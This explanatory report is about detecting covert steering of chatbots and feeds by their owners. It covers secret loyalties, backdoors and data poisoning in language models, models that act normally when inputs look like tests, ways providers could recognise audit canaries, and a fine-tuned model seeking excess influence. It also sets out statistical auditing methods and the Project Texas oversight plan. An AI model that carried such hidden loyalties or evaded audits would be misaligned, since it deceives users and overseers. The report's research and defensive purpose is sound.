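# Detecting covert steering of AI models and feeds by their owners

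## What covert steering is and where it can enter a system

Covert steering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to an AI chatbot or a recommendation feed that makes its outputs serve its owner's interests. "Owner" here means anyone able to change how the system behaves: a company, an executive, or a state with power over the company. Most of the concern is about influence across borders. People around the world get news and opinion from TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance built, from X, which the American businessman Elon Musk controls, and from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek. If one of these owners steered the system for users abroad, those users would have trouble noticing, because a feed shows each user different posts and a chatbot writes each answer afresh. Outsiders therefore have no common copy to check, as they would with a newspaper's front page.

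### Three conditions

Covert steering occurs when someone with control over a system deliberately makes its outputs favour a particular party without disclosing it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the favoured party the principal. The term is useful because the principal and the system's owner can be different. A company might tilt its chatbot to please a government, or an engineer might tilt it to favour a foreign government without the company's knowledge.

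If any one of these conditions is missing, the case is something more ordinary. An owner who declares a preference is not steering covertly, however much the preference matters. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that in 2023 Twitter, now X, published ranking code that multiplied the scores of paying "Blue-verified" authors by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not. The boost was deliberate and favoured the company's own subscription business, but anyone could read the code. Kwon and colleagues draw a similar line for chatbots. Governments, markets and the press can act as some check on a loyalty that a developer writes into its model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, whereas a secret loyalty is designed to escape them.

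Censorship under a published law also differs from covert steering, though the boundary is less clear. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre need not imply a secret order. But those rules govern services offered to the public inside China, and a user in Brazil may never have heard of them. If a company applies them abroad without saying so, or suppresses more than the law requires, it begins to meet the third condition.

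A skew (a measured difference in outputs, whatever its cause) may also be unintended. A model that learned mostly from one country's press will tend to repeat that press. The causes are harder to separate in feeds. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), argues that many effects people blame on either users or "the algorithm" come from the two acting on each other, and that researchers are not close to explaining these feedback loops. In his best example, Facebook deliberately changed its feed in 2018 to favour friends and family over brands and media, but the change gave more reach to content that provoked outrage, the opposite of what the company wanted. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a related fault in X's feed, which treats outrage as a sign of interest. Musk's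 company xAI likewise said it was an accident that its chatbot Grok had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions.

Outsiders can measure whether outputs favour someone and compare the results with what the owner has published. Purpose is harder to establish because the evidence is in company records and people's memories. Most of the disagreement in this field is about attribution, which means showing that a skew came from an owner's deliberate act and not from users, data, law or accident.

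### How a feed chooses what to show

The program behind a feed, the ranker, works by scoring. It takes a pool of posts or videos and predicts how a given user would react to each one. It multiplies every prediction by a weight that stands for how much the platform values that reaction, adds up the results, and puts the highest totals on the screen. TikTok's version became public through an internal document that a *New York Times* columnist obtained and wrote about (Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*). Gizmodo printed the equation in it, which the document itself described as highly simplified:

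P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The P terms are probabilities, E is an expected viewing time, and the V terms are the values TikTok puts on each. Smith lists four goals from the same document, and one of them is "platform value". Some self-interest is therefore ordinary in a ranker, and finding it doesn't by itself show covert steering.

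*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes a platform's predictions of user behaviour from the weights it gives to each kind of behaviour, which helps in thinking about steering. Later behaviour can prove the predictions wrong. The weights are the platform's judgment of what a like or a comment is worth, and the platform can easily change them.

A small change in scoring can change what a user sees. In a made-up example, a ranker gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 6, and watching to the end 0.6. For one user, it predicts a 12% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and a 62% chance of finishing a video about a street protest. The video's score is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.372 = 0.612. A cooking video gets 15%, 1.5% and 60%, so its score is 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.600. With one place left in the feed, the ranker shows the protest video. Then someone adds a rule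 that cuts the score of any video about the protest by 3%. The 0.612 falls to 0.594, and the user sees the cooking video instead. The protest video still appears in search.

A penalty of that size matters only near the cut-off. A protest video that scored 0.650 would fall to 0.631 and still get in. But a large platform runs an enormous number of these contests a day, and many will be close.

The rule doesn't have to mention the protest either. Without the penalty, raising the weight of a like from 1 to 1.5 is enough for the cooking video to win by 0.675 to 0.672. If videos on an awkward subject tend to draw comments while others draw likes, this kind of change to a general weight will push the subject down, and an engineer reading the code will see routine tuning. Platforms adjust these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It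 Tell Us?* points out, so a covert change would be one among many. Li and Gao note that X's published weight for a reply was 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5.0 in the figures the company released in August 2026. A cut that large changes which posts rank highest, whatever the reason for it.

Small interventions can also have large effects, because a post that fewer people see has fewer people to pass it on. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and found that lowering the chance that a user would see it by 10% made almost no difference, but lowering it by 20% cut the post's reach tenfold. He warns against reading anything into the exact figures, which depend on the simulated network, but the jump explains why demotion is attractive to anyone who wants to avoid notice. The author's followers still find the post in their feeds, and low reach is not suspicious in itself. On TikTok,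 according to research he cites, an account's most popular video has on average 64 times the views of its median one, so a creator has no particular reason to find a tenfold drop suspicious.

Outsiders know X's ranker unusually well because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer traced a post through the 2025 release. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each. The system then takes a weighted sum of these predictions and multiplies it by a series of factors. By default, a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75% of its score, and a reply keeps 75% of what remains, so a stranger's reply ends up with about 56%. The 3% penalty in the example is small compared with these reductions, which X applies for ordinary reasons. Filters then remove some posts, and the rest go into the timeline along with advertisements.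 An owner could intervene at any stage by leaving a post out of the pool, lowering its score or filtering it afterwards.

On most platforms, only staff who can read the live settings would see covert steering. X's 2025 code release changed this less than one might expect. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depended on something the release left out, including the prediction model and the real values of all 30 ranking weights, which the public code set to 0.0. They also found that Grok could label each post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is for metrics only. Nothing in the release contradicts this, but services outside the release could also read the label.

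X disclosed more in August 2026, when it published its core ranking engine and model configuration and added a feature that lets users see whether its ranking systems have affected their posts, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Even with a full release, outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

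### How a chatbot is built, and where an owner could step in

A chatbot rests on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model continues a piece of text. Rankers also have weights, but nobody sets a chatbot's by hand. In the first phase of training, a program adjusts the weights over trillions of words until the model predicts text well. The second phase, post-training, uses chosen examples and ratings of answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant with a tone, things it refuses to do, and something like opinions. The company then builds a product around the model by adding standing instructions that users do not see, connecting a search engine, and screening answers before they reach users. After release, it keeps replacing parts of this system with newer versions.

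| Point of entry | What an owner could change | Who could see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The mix of texts the model learns from | Staff who handle the data; outsiders rarely, even when they can download the weights |
| Later tuning | The examples and ratings that shape its answers | A small team inside the company |
| Hidden instructions | Text added to every conversation | Staff who run the service; users only if the text leaks or the company publishes it |
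| Search sources | Which sites the chatbot can read, and which come first | Staff and the search supplier; users in part, from the links under an answer |
| Output filters | Which answers the service blocks or alters | Staff; users may notice a refusal but cannot read the rule |
| Updates | Any of the above, after an audit has ended | Staff; outsiders only by repeating their earlier tests |

How much of this an auditor can check depends on access. An auditor with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees the code, the weights or the activity inside the model. Most audits are black-box. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one involved reading source code, and it did not concern a recommender system. They add that black-box methods can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why.

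Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give outsiders much of white-box access, but not to every part of the system. The training data usually stays private, and the owner adds the instructions, search and filters on its own servers, so finding no steering in the downloaded DeepSeek model does not rule it out in the DeepSeek app. Steering can also combine these parts. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) mention in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, that hidden instructions could contain the phrase that triggers a behaviour planted in training. Someone testing only the weights would have no reason to try that phrase.

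Training data is the one entry point open to outsiders as well as the owner. Much of it comes from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne describe a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" who had no access to DeepSeek but placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety limits. They also cite work in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. So proof that a behaviour was planted does not by itself show that the owner planted it. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering there points more towards an insider or an intruder, although it can also include ratings from ordinary users.

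Banerjee and Aarne write mainly about attackers who tamper with a model against the company's wishes, and some of their defences work less well when the company is the suspect. For example, they recommend checking that the weights on the servers match an approved version. This would expose someone who had swapped the weights, but it would not detect steering in a version the owner had approved. They do recognise that executives can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as business need.

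Search and filtering have received less attention than training, yet an owner can change them in an afternoon. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta's AI agent, Muse. Files exported from one of its virtual machines in September 2026 included a list of blocked web addresses, which the system presents to the agent as a "safety blocklist". The list included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. A licensing dispute would explain their inclusion as well as a political motive would, and the "safety" label supports neither explanation.

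An auditor's findings about a chatbot apply only to the version tested, so an update can make them out of date. Banerjee (2026) observes in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that developers keep training the leading models after release.

### Kinds of hidden objective

Banerjee and Aarne divide planted objectives into three kinds. One is systematic bias, which appears whenever a particular subject comes up, as in a model that takes the Chinese Communist Party's side in any conversation about China. They consider this kind the least worrying because an evaluator can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions and reading the answers. They concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like, so an official test of bias can easily turn into a political fight. An evaluator who finds a bias still has to explain where it came from.

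A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a phrase, or signs that the model is working on American government software, which could lead it to introduce small security flaws. Testers who never encounter the trigger see only normal behaviour, so a backdoor is much harder to find than a bias.

The last kind, which they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, is a standing disposition to advance the principal's interests without any trigger. Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) that someone who plants a backdoor decides when the model acts and what it does, while someone who plants a loyalty decides only the goal. The model then has to work out what would help the principal in each situation and whether acting would be too risky. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet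 have the awareness or independence for this. In the later essay, Banerjee thinks it is already fairly straightforward to train in a loyalty that behaves as intended, and is least sure whether a model could keep one hidden.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions instead of into three categories, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly describes these dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates, from responding to a single trigger the attacker chose to continuously assessing the context. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed act to whatever it judges useful. A model that praises one company when a prompt contains a code word has a backdoor in the IAPS scheme but a narrow secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' scheme, so a claim that secret loyalties already exist may be true under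 one scheme and premature under the other. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models and get them past black-box audits.

The dimensions also help explain why some kinds of covert steering are easier to catch. Ordinary testing will find a behaviour that comes up often and always takes the same form. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger shows no pattern until someone finds the trigger. Joe Kwon describes methods that search for triggers by looking for the unusually short path they create between an input and an output. A model acting on its own judgment may have no such path. It can help its principal in a different way each time, and behave normally when an input looks like a test.

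In exchange, the auditor gets a short list of suspects. A trigger could be almost any string of characters, but only a limited number of people and governments could plausibly have a model working for them. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 counting every technical insider at the leading laboratories. If the auditor already suspects an owner, the list can start with just that owner and the owner's government. Joe Kwon cautions that each name takes a lot of testing, since the tester has to tell steady favouritism from noise across many different situations.

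A ranker does not plan, so it cannot be loyal in the full sense, but it can be steered in the simpler ways. A permanent 3% penalty on a subject is a systematic bias, while the same penalty applied only in one country during the week before an election is much more like a backdoor. An auditor who tests in another country or at another time will miss it.

People worried about covert steering have proposed three responses. Some would test a system's outputs by comparing what it gives to users who differ only in country, language or the party they ask about. Others would inspect the system itself, as TikTok offered with Project Texas, its plan to let the American company Oracle review its code. A third group would change the owner, arguing that no audit can stop an owner from altering the system the next day. Sceptics reply that a measured skew rarely proves that the owner caused it, because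 users, data, law and accident can all cause the same skew.

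## The case for testing outputs from outside

An owner who wants to influence many people has to change what those people see. It can keep its ranking weights, training data and hidden instructions secret, but it has to send the results to its users, and an auditor can sign up as a user. This is the main argument for testing from outside, and it applies wherever the owner has intervened in the system, because a chatbot's answers will reflect a doctored search index as well as doctored training data.

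Outside tests also need no permission, because even a company that refuses to show its code to a foreign regulator can't easily refuse to serve the foreign public. People who distrust each other can run the same test. If an American laboratory reports that a Chinese chatbot favours Beijing, Chinese researchers can send the chatbot the same prompts and publish what they get, then try equivalent prompts on an American chatbot. An inspection inside the company is much harder to repeat, since the company decides who comes in.

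### Running a differential test

Differential testing means running the same test while changing one factor, such as the user's country, and comparing the results. The auditor starts by naming a suspected principal and choosing matched controls, which are cases as similar as possible in every other respect. If the auditor suspects that a chatbot favours the Chinese government, they might write questions about border disputes, protest crackdowns and corruption cases in China, then parallel questions about India, Russia, Turkey and the United States. No two crackdowns are alike, so a critic can always dispute a match, but using several controls helps. If the chatbot is gentler on China than on one other country, something peculiar to that country's case might explain the difference, but this explanation is much weaker if the chatbot is gentler on China than on ten others.

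The auditor then holds the prompt or the account constant and picks one factor to vary. Changing the party named in a question shows whether the system favours one party over another. Changing the country the user connects from, or the identity the user claims, shows whether the system treats some users differently. Differences between languages are harder to interpret, because a model learns from different texts in each one. Repeating the test on a later date shows whether the system has changed.

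Everything else has to stay the same, including settings that seem unrelated to the subject. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would take more resources or influence than its tasks required. When the model reasoned before answering, its replies were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. An auditor who tested only the default setting would have missed the change, although many users might have encountered it.

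To test a feed, an auditor needs sock puppets, which are dummy accounts that behave like a certain kind of user. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks and used location-spoofing software to make them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each week, nine accounts spent their first day watching up to 400 videos aligned with the Democrats, and nine did the same with Republican videos. The other three, all in Georgia, skipped this stage and served as neutral controls. For the next six days, each account watched whatever TikTok recommended, ten videos at a time with an hour's pause between batches. The researchers then paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer record in each pair to the length of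 the shorter one.

*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* matched the Republican and Democratic channels it used for the first day by followers and likes, but the two groups still differed in more than party. The paper reports that the Republican channels were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders.

Once the auditor has collected enough outputs, graders score them without being told which arm of the test each one came from. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label each video's transcript, took the majority vote, and checked the labels against human judgments. Automated graders have biases too. Kaplan argues that these mostly cancel when the same grader scores a model before and after a change. They don't cancel when the test varies which party is named, because the grader can read the name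 and may be more lenient toward China or the United States. The auditor can replace the names with neutral labels, although the details of a case often reveal the party, and can check whether graders built in different countries agree.

A good test also includes a comparison in which nothing has changed. Kaplan asked every version of each model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers, so the true difference had to be zero. On the questions about self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 points. The same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. An auditor who skips this check could easily report a gap of that size as a finding.

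### Comparing two countries and two topics

A single comparison usually leaves several innocent explanations open. Difference-in-differences, a method common in economics, rules out some of them by comparing two gaps. For example, an auditor might suspect that a chatbot defends its owner's home government more strongly to users in Kenya than to users in Brazil. The auditor asks about a protest crackdown by that government and a similar one by another, and graders record how often the answers defend the government in question.

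| Answers that defend the government | Brazil | Kenya | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crackdown by the owner's home government | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Similar crackdown by another government | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

The 12-point gap in the top row looks suspicious, but the chatbot may simply be more deferential to governments in Kenya, since it also defends the other government more often there, by 5 points. Subtracting 5 from 12 leaves a gap of 7 points. This figure excludes anything that affects both topics equally in Kenya, and anything that makes the home government's crackdown easier to defend in both countries.

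The calculation assumes that the gap between the countries would have been the same for both topics without special treatment, which may be false. If Kenyan news sites reprint more of the home government's press releases and the chatbot searches those sites, the 7 points could appear without any action by the owner. The method also misses steering that the owner applies everywhere. In Brazil, the chatbot defends the home government 10 points more often than the other one. This could also be steering, but the subtraction removes it. To investigate those 10 points, the auditor has to compare parties again, with more controls.

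### How many trials a test needs

Chatbots and feeds give varying results even when nobody has changed them, so a small test can easily produce a false difference or miss a real one. A common rule gives the approximate number of trials needed in each arm:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference the auditor wants to detect. The rule comes from Lehr (1992), *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, and John D. Cook's *Binary outcome sample size calculator* uses this version for yes-or-no outcomes. The rule assumes a 5% significance level, so the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and 80% power, so it detects a real difference of size d 80% of the time. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two choices.

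Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of questions about one government and 25% of questions about another. Then p is 0.225 and d is 0.05, and the auditor needs about 1,100 trials per arm. The auditor would need about 26,000 per arm to tell 20% from 21%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, which makes small skews hard to detect. This is a particular problem for feeds, where a penalty of a few percent can decide which posts appear.

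Difference-in-differences needs about four times as many trials as a simple comparison because it combines the noise of four measurements instead of two. The table has twice as many cells as a simple comparison has arms, and each cell needs about twice as many trials. Detecting the 7-point effect in the example would take about 1,560 answers per cell, or more than 6,000 in total.

An audit can need fewer questions if it puts the same ones to both systems and analyses the difference on each question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some questions are hard for any model, and pairing the answers removes the variation caused by this shared difficulty. In one of his examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third. An auditor can use the same method to compare answers from two countries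 or two dates.

### Repeats and multiple comparisons

The formula assumes independent trials, and a hundred answers to one prompt are not independent. They show accurately how the system responds to that prompt, but very little about how it treats the subject in general. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and repeating each question cuts the variance of the overall score by at most two-thirds. By that arithmetic, 1,100 answers from asking 11 prompts 100 times each give an overall score only about as precise as one from 32 answers to different prompts.

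Related questions cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and counted the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit. In a feed, what an account watches early on affects what it sees later, so the account is the safer unit. Ibrahim and colleagues recorded 284,093 recommendations from just 323 usable runs.

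Auditors also mislead themselves by making many comparisons and reporting only the striking ones. If someone tests an unbiased system on 20 topics at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing 20 topics in each of ten countries would produce about ten false alarms on average.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Holm's method ranks the results from strongest to weakest. With 200 comparisons, the strongest must pass at 5% divided by 200, the next at 5% divided by 199, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out. A stricter threshold requires more data. To tell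 20% from 25% at 5% divided by 200, the auditor needs about 2,800 trials per arm, compared with 1,100 at 5%.

An auditor could avoid the problem by testing one overall average, but the average may hide a skew confined to a few subjects. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average across seven traits didn't move, although some of the traits did. Kaplan picked the two that had shifted most clearly and wrote new questions for them. The drop on self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12. Effects chosen for their size often shrink when retested. An auditor who finds a skew while exploring should publish a plan for a second test, then use new prompts to confirm the result.

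### Behavioural canaries

A differential test only shows how a system behaves at the time of the test, and the owner can change the system the next day. A behavioural canary is a fixed, secret test that the auditor repeats on a schedule. A change in the results is a sign that the system has changed. For a chatbot, the canary might be 200 ordinary-looking questions about the suspected principal and its controls, which the auditor sends every week and after every announced update.

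For a feed, the auditor can keep dummy accounts running, or publish matched "seeded" posts on sensitive and neutral subjects and record each one's reach. Both methods give noisy results. An old account's feed changes as its history grows, so running the same script on a new account each week gives a cleaner comparison. On TikTok, reach varies so much between videos from the same account that a handful of seeded posts would provide almost no evidence.

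*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses the term for a narrower test of whether a company trains on documents it has promised not to use. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and rewards the chatbot for answering them in an odd style, such as with a run of emojis. If the company trains on those conversations, the next model will lean slightly towards that style when it sees the marker. In simulated training runs, with the planted conversations making up 1% of the data, the test caught 67% of violations on one set of documents at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The test detects broken promises about data, not political tilt, but auditors could use the same approach to check other promises.

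Canaries work only if the owner cannot recognise them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could spot unusual queries and send them to the model it claims to run. The prompts must therefore look like normal use. Rivals need the prompts to repeat the test, but once the prompts are public, the owner can recognise them too. One solution is for the auditor to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts before the test and the prompts themselves at the end. Anyone can then confirm that the auditor didn't pick them afterwards to suit the result.

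Feeds are harder to test from outside because platforms already look for fake accounts, usually for good reasons. Of the 567 runs that Ibrahim and colleagues attempted, 244 did not meet their standards, partly because TikTok shut down accounts and partly because internet connections failed. After 11 November 2024, stronger bot detection stopped the study. A platform can therefore make an outside test impractical even when the test needs no permission.

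### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Computer scientists have developed a more general kind of canary, which detects any change in a model, whatever the subject. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two piles of text. One pile comes from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service today. A program scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same word or word fragment. The distance between the piles is then:

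distance = (average similarity within pile A) + (average similarity within pile B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both piles come from the same model, an answer is as similar to those in the other pile as to those in its own, and the distance is close to zero. To judge whether a distance is too large to be chance, the program can shuffle the answers between the piles many times and count how often the shuffled piles are at least as far apart. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

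Later methods are cheap enough to run all the time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible next words. In laboratory trials, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. It would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found 37 suspected changes and asked some of the providers about earlier ones. Two didn't reply, and two said they could not share details. The method works only on services that reveal these probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so.

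Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for prompts on which two words are almost tied to be the first word of the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie so that only one word appears. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

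Anyone who repeats a test for months faces the multiple-comparisons problem again. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of money and bets, batch after batch, that the old and new answers will score differently. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes the money grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor announces a change only at 20 units, so they can check the results as often as they like. The test compares scores for a chosen behaviour, which was toxicity in the paper's main experiment but could be favourability towards a government. It needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change. The auditor can also set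 a tolerance to ignore trivial shifts.

Honest companies produce differences too, because they choose their own settings for randomness and add default instructions, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore adjusts for shifts that affect every answer before counting the answers that still look unlike the claimed model's. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model secretly answered 10% of 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never did. A lightly retuned version of a model might be just as hard to catch this way.

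A model's version label does not reliably show which configuration produced an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of the identifier that OpenAI attaches to its answers and found that none of six model names pointed reliably to a single configuration over two months. They add that one name can lead to different configurations for different users or regions, for instance during a gradual rollout. An auditor comparing Brazil with Kenya should therefore send both sets of prompts over the same hours and in random order. Otherwise, a rollout partway through the test could look like discrimination between countries.

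A changed canary shows that something changed and roughly when, but not why. Chauvin and colleagues give examples with very different causes. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went undetected for weeks. The same year, altered instructions reached users of Grok on X three times. Two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. A suitable canary could have dated all four events but not distinguished between them. It would also have had to run in the right place, since a test of Grok's developer service might miss instructions added only on X.

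The date is still useful because investigators can ask the company about a particular day, and the auditor knows when to repeat the larger, more expensive differential test. If the answers about one government have changed and the control answers have not, routine maintenance is a less likely explanation. To make this comparison, the auditor needs answers saved from before the change. Checks for change would not detect steering if the owner had steered the system the same way since the first day.

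### Rare triggers

All these methods are poor at detecting behaviour that almost never appears. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 triggers a planted behaviour. The chance that 30,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.99999^30,000, or about 74%, so the auditor has only about a 26% chance of seeing it even once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts.

The rule of three, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives the same answer. If an event does not occur in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is no higher than 3/n. After 30,000 clean answers, the auditor can rule out behaviour more common than about one prompt in 10,000, but not the behaviour in this example, which affects one in 100,000. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would still give 10,000 steered answers daily.

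Seeing the behaviour once may not be enough either, because a single slanted answer among 300,000 looks like ordinary noise. The auditor would have to notice it and then repeat that prompt many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) offers some help with a method that estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer. The method tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of prompts, then extends that trend to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries. This should work best for behaviour that some prompts come close to producing. There may be no trend to extend if a backdoor does nothing until an exact phrase appears.

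The auditor's best response is to sample conversations where the principal has something to gain, rather than sampling at random, because behaviour that is rare overall may be common there. If it appears in one of every 100 answers about an election, asking 300 questions about that election gives a 95% chance of finding it. This works only if the auditor guesses the right subject, and often the right country, language and week as well.

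An auditor has no clues for guessing a secret code phrase. Few ordinary users would type it either, so it could affect many people only if the owner inserted it into their conversations, for instance through the hidden instructions. An auditor testing the public app would then see the same steered behaviour as users. If the owner inserted the phrase only for selected people, such as the staff of a foreign ministry, an auditor would need access to one of their accounts, or to a dummy account that the system misclassified as one, to detect the steering.

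## The case for inspecting the system from inside

An inspector who can read a chatbot's hidden instructions can look up a secret phrase instead of guessing it. Supporters of inspection make the same argument about every other part of a system. A company keeps records of how its product works and how it came to work that way, and only those records and the people who made them can show who changed what and why.

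In the earlier example, a ranker cuts the score of every protest video by 3%. An outside auditor who detected the effect would still not know the cause. Inside the company, the penalty is a line of code or an entry in a settings file. Software companies normally keep a history of such changes showing who made each one, who approved it and when, often with a note of the reason. An inspector can find the record of the change and question the people named in it.

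The inspector can also run one pool of videos through the ranker twice, with the penalty and without it. The videos are the same both times, so differences between users or countries can't explain a change in the ranking. This kind of test can also clear an owner. If the skew remains after the inspector removes every rule that touches the subject, the more likely cause is users' behaviour, or what the model learned from it. Access logs could have shown whether rogue employees really made two of the changes to Grok's instructions in 2025.

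An inspector with inside access can also review a change before release and hold it back until someone has explained it, whereas outside tests begin once users are receiving the outputs.

A July 2024 declaration by David Newman, then the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department's National Security Division, gives an example of what insiders can reveal. It appears, partly blacked out, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) for TikTok's challenge to a law requiring its sale. Newman summarised voluntary interviews with people who knew TikTok's operations. They described a tool inside Lark, ByteDance's office software, that could suppress content when a user wrote certain words. An outside tester could at most have noticed some posts doing badly. Some of the tool's rules applied only to users in China, but others may have reached users elsewhere. Around 2022, TikTok was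 investigating whether anyone had ever used such rules in the United States. Newman did not report the answer, and a summary of interviews is much weaker evidence than the tool's own logs would be.

### CFIUS and the purchase of Musical.ly

The most ambitious attempt to inspect a feed from inside grew out of a dispute over a company purchase. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of the heads of several government agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can accept a purchase on conditions, which it writes into an agreement and monitors, or refer the case to the president, who can order the buyer to sell.

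ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a short-video app, in November 2017 and moved most of its users to TikTok in August 2018. CFIUS sent its first questionnaire in October 2019, nearly two years after the purchase. By Newman's account, it opened a formal review in June 2020, found two proposals from ByteDance inadequate, and referred the case to President Trump on 1 August. Two weeks later he ordered ByteDance to give up the assets it used to run TikTok in the United States. ByteDance challenged the order in court, which paused the case in February 2021 while the company negotiated with the new Biden administration.

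The two sides exchanged about 20 drafts of a national security agreement, and TikTok submitted the last one on 23 August 2022. The plan became publicly known as Project Texas. Much of it concerned Americans' personal data, which officials feared China could use for spying, but a large part dealt with the possibility of Beijing influencing what Americans saw.

### What Project Texas would have closed off

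ByteDance's simplest way to steer the American feed would have been to tell its American staff to do it. The plan therefore moved everyone who handled US user data, TikTok's code or content moderation into a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security. Researchers Matt Perault and Samm Sacks, who attended a company briefing on the design in January 2023, report in *Project Texas* (2023) that the subsidiary's board would answer to CFIUS rather than ByteDance, and that its staff would all be US citizens or green-card holders. The government could reject any new employee. The draft agreement specified three directors, all subject to government approval and none with ties to ByteDance.

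Under the plan, ByteDance's engineers would keep writing the software but would deliver each update to a "transparency centre" run by the American company Oracle. Oracle and a separate inspector approved by CFIUS would examine the update before it reached American phones. Oracle would then add a digital signature, without which the software could not run, and send the update to the Apple and Google app stores.

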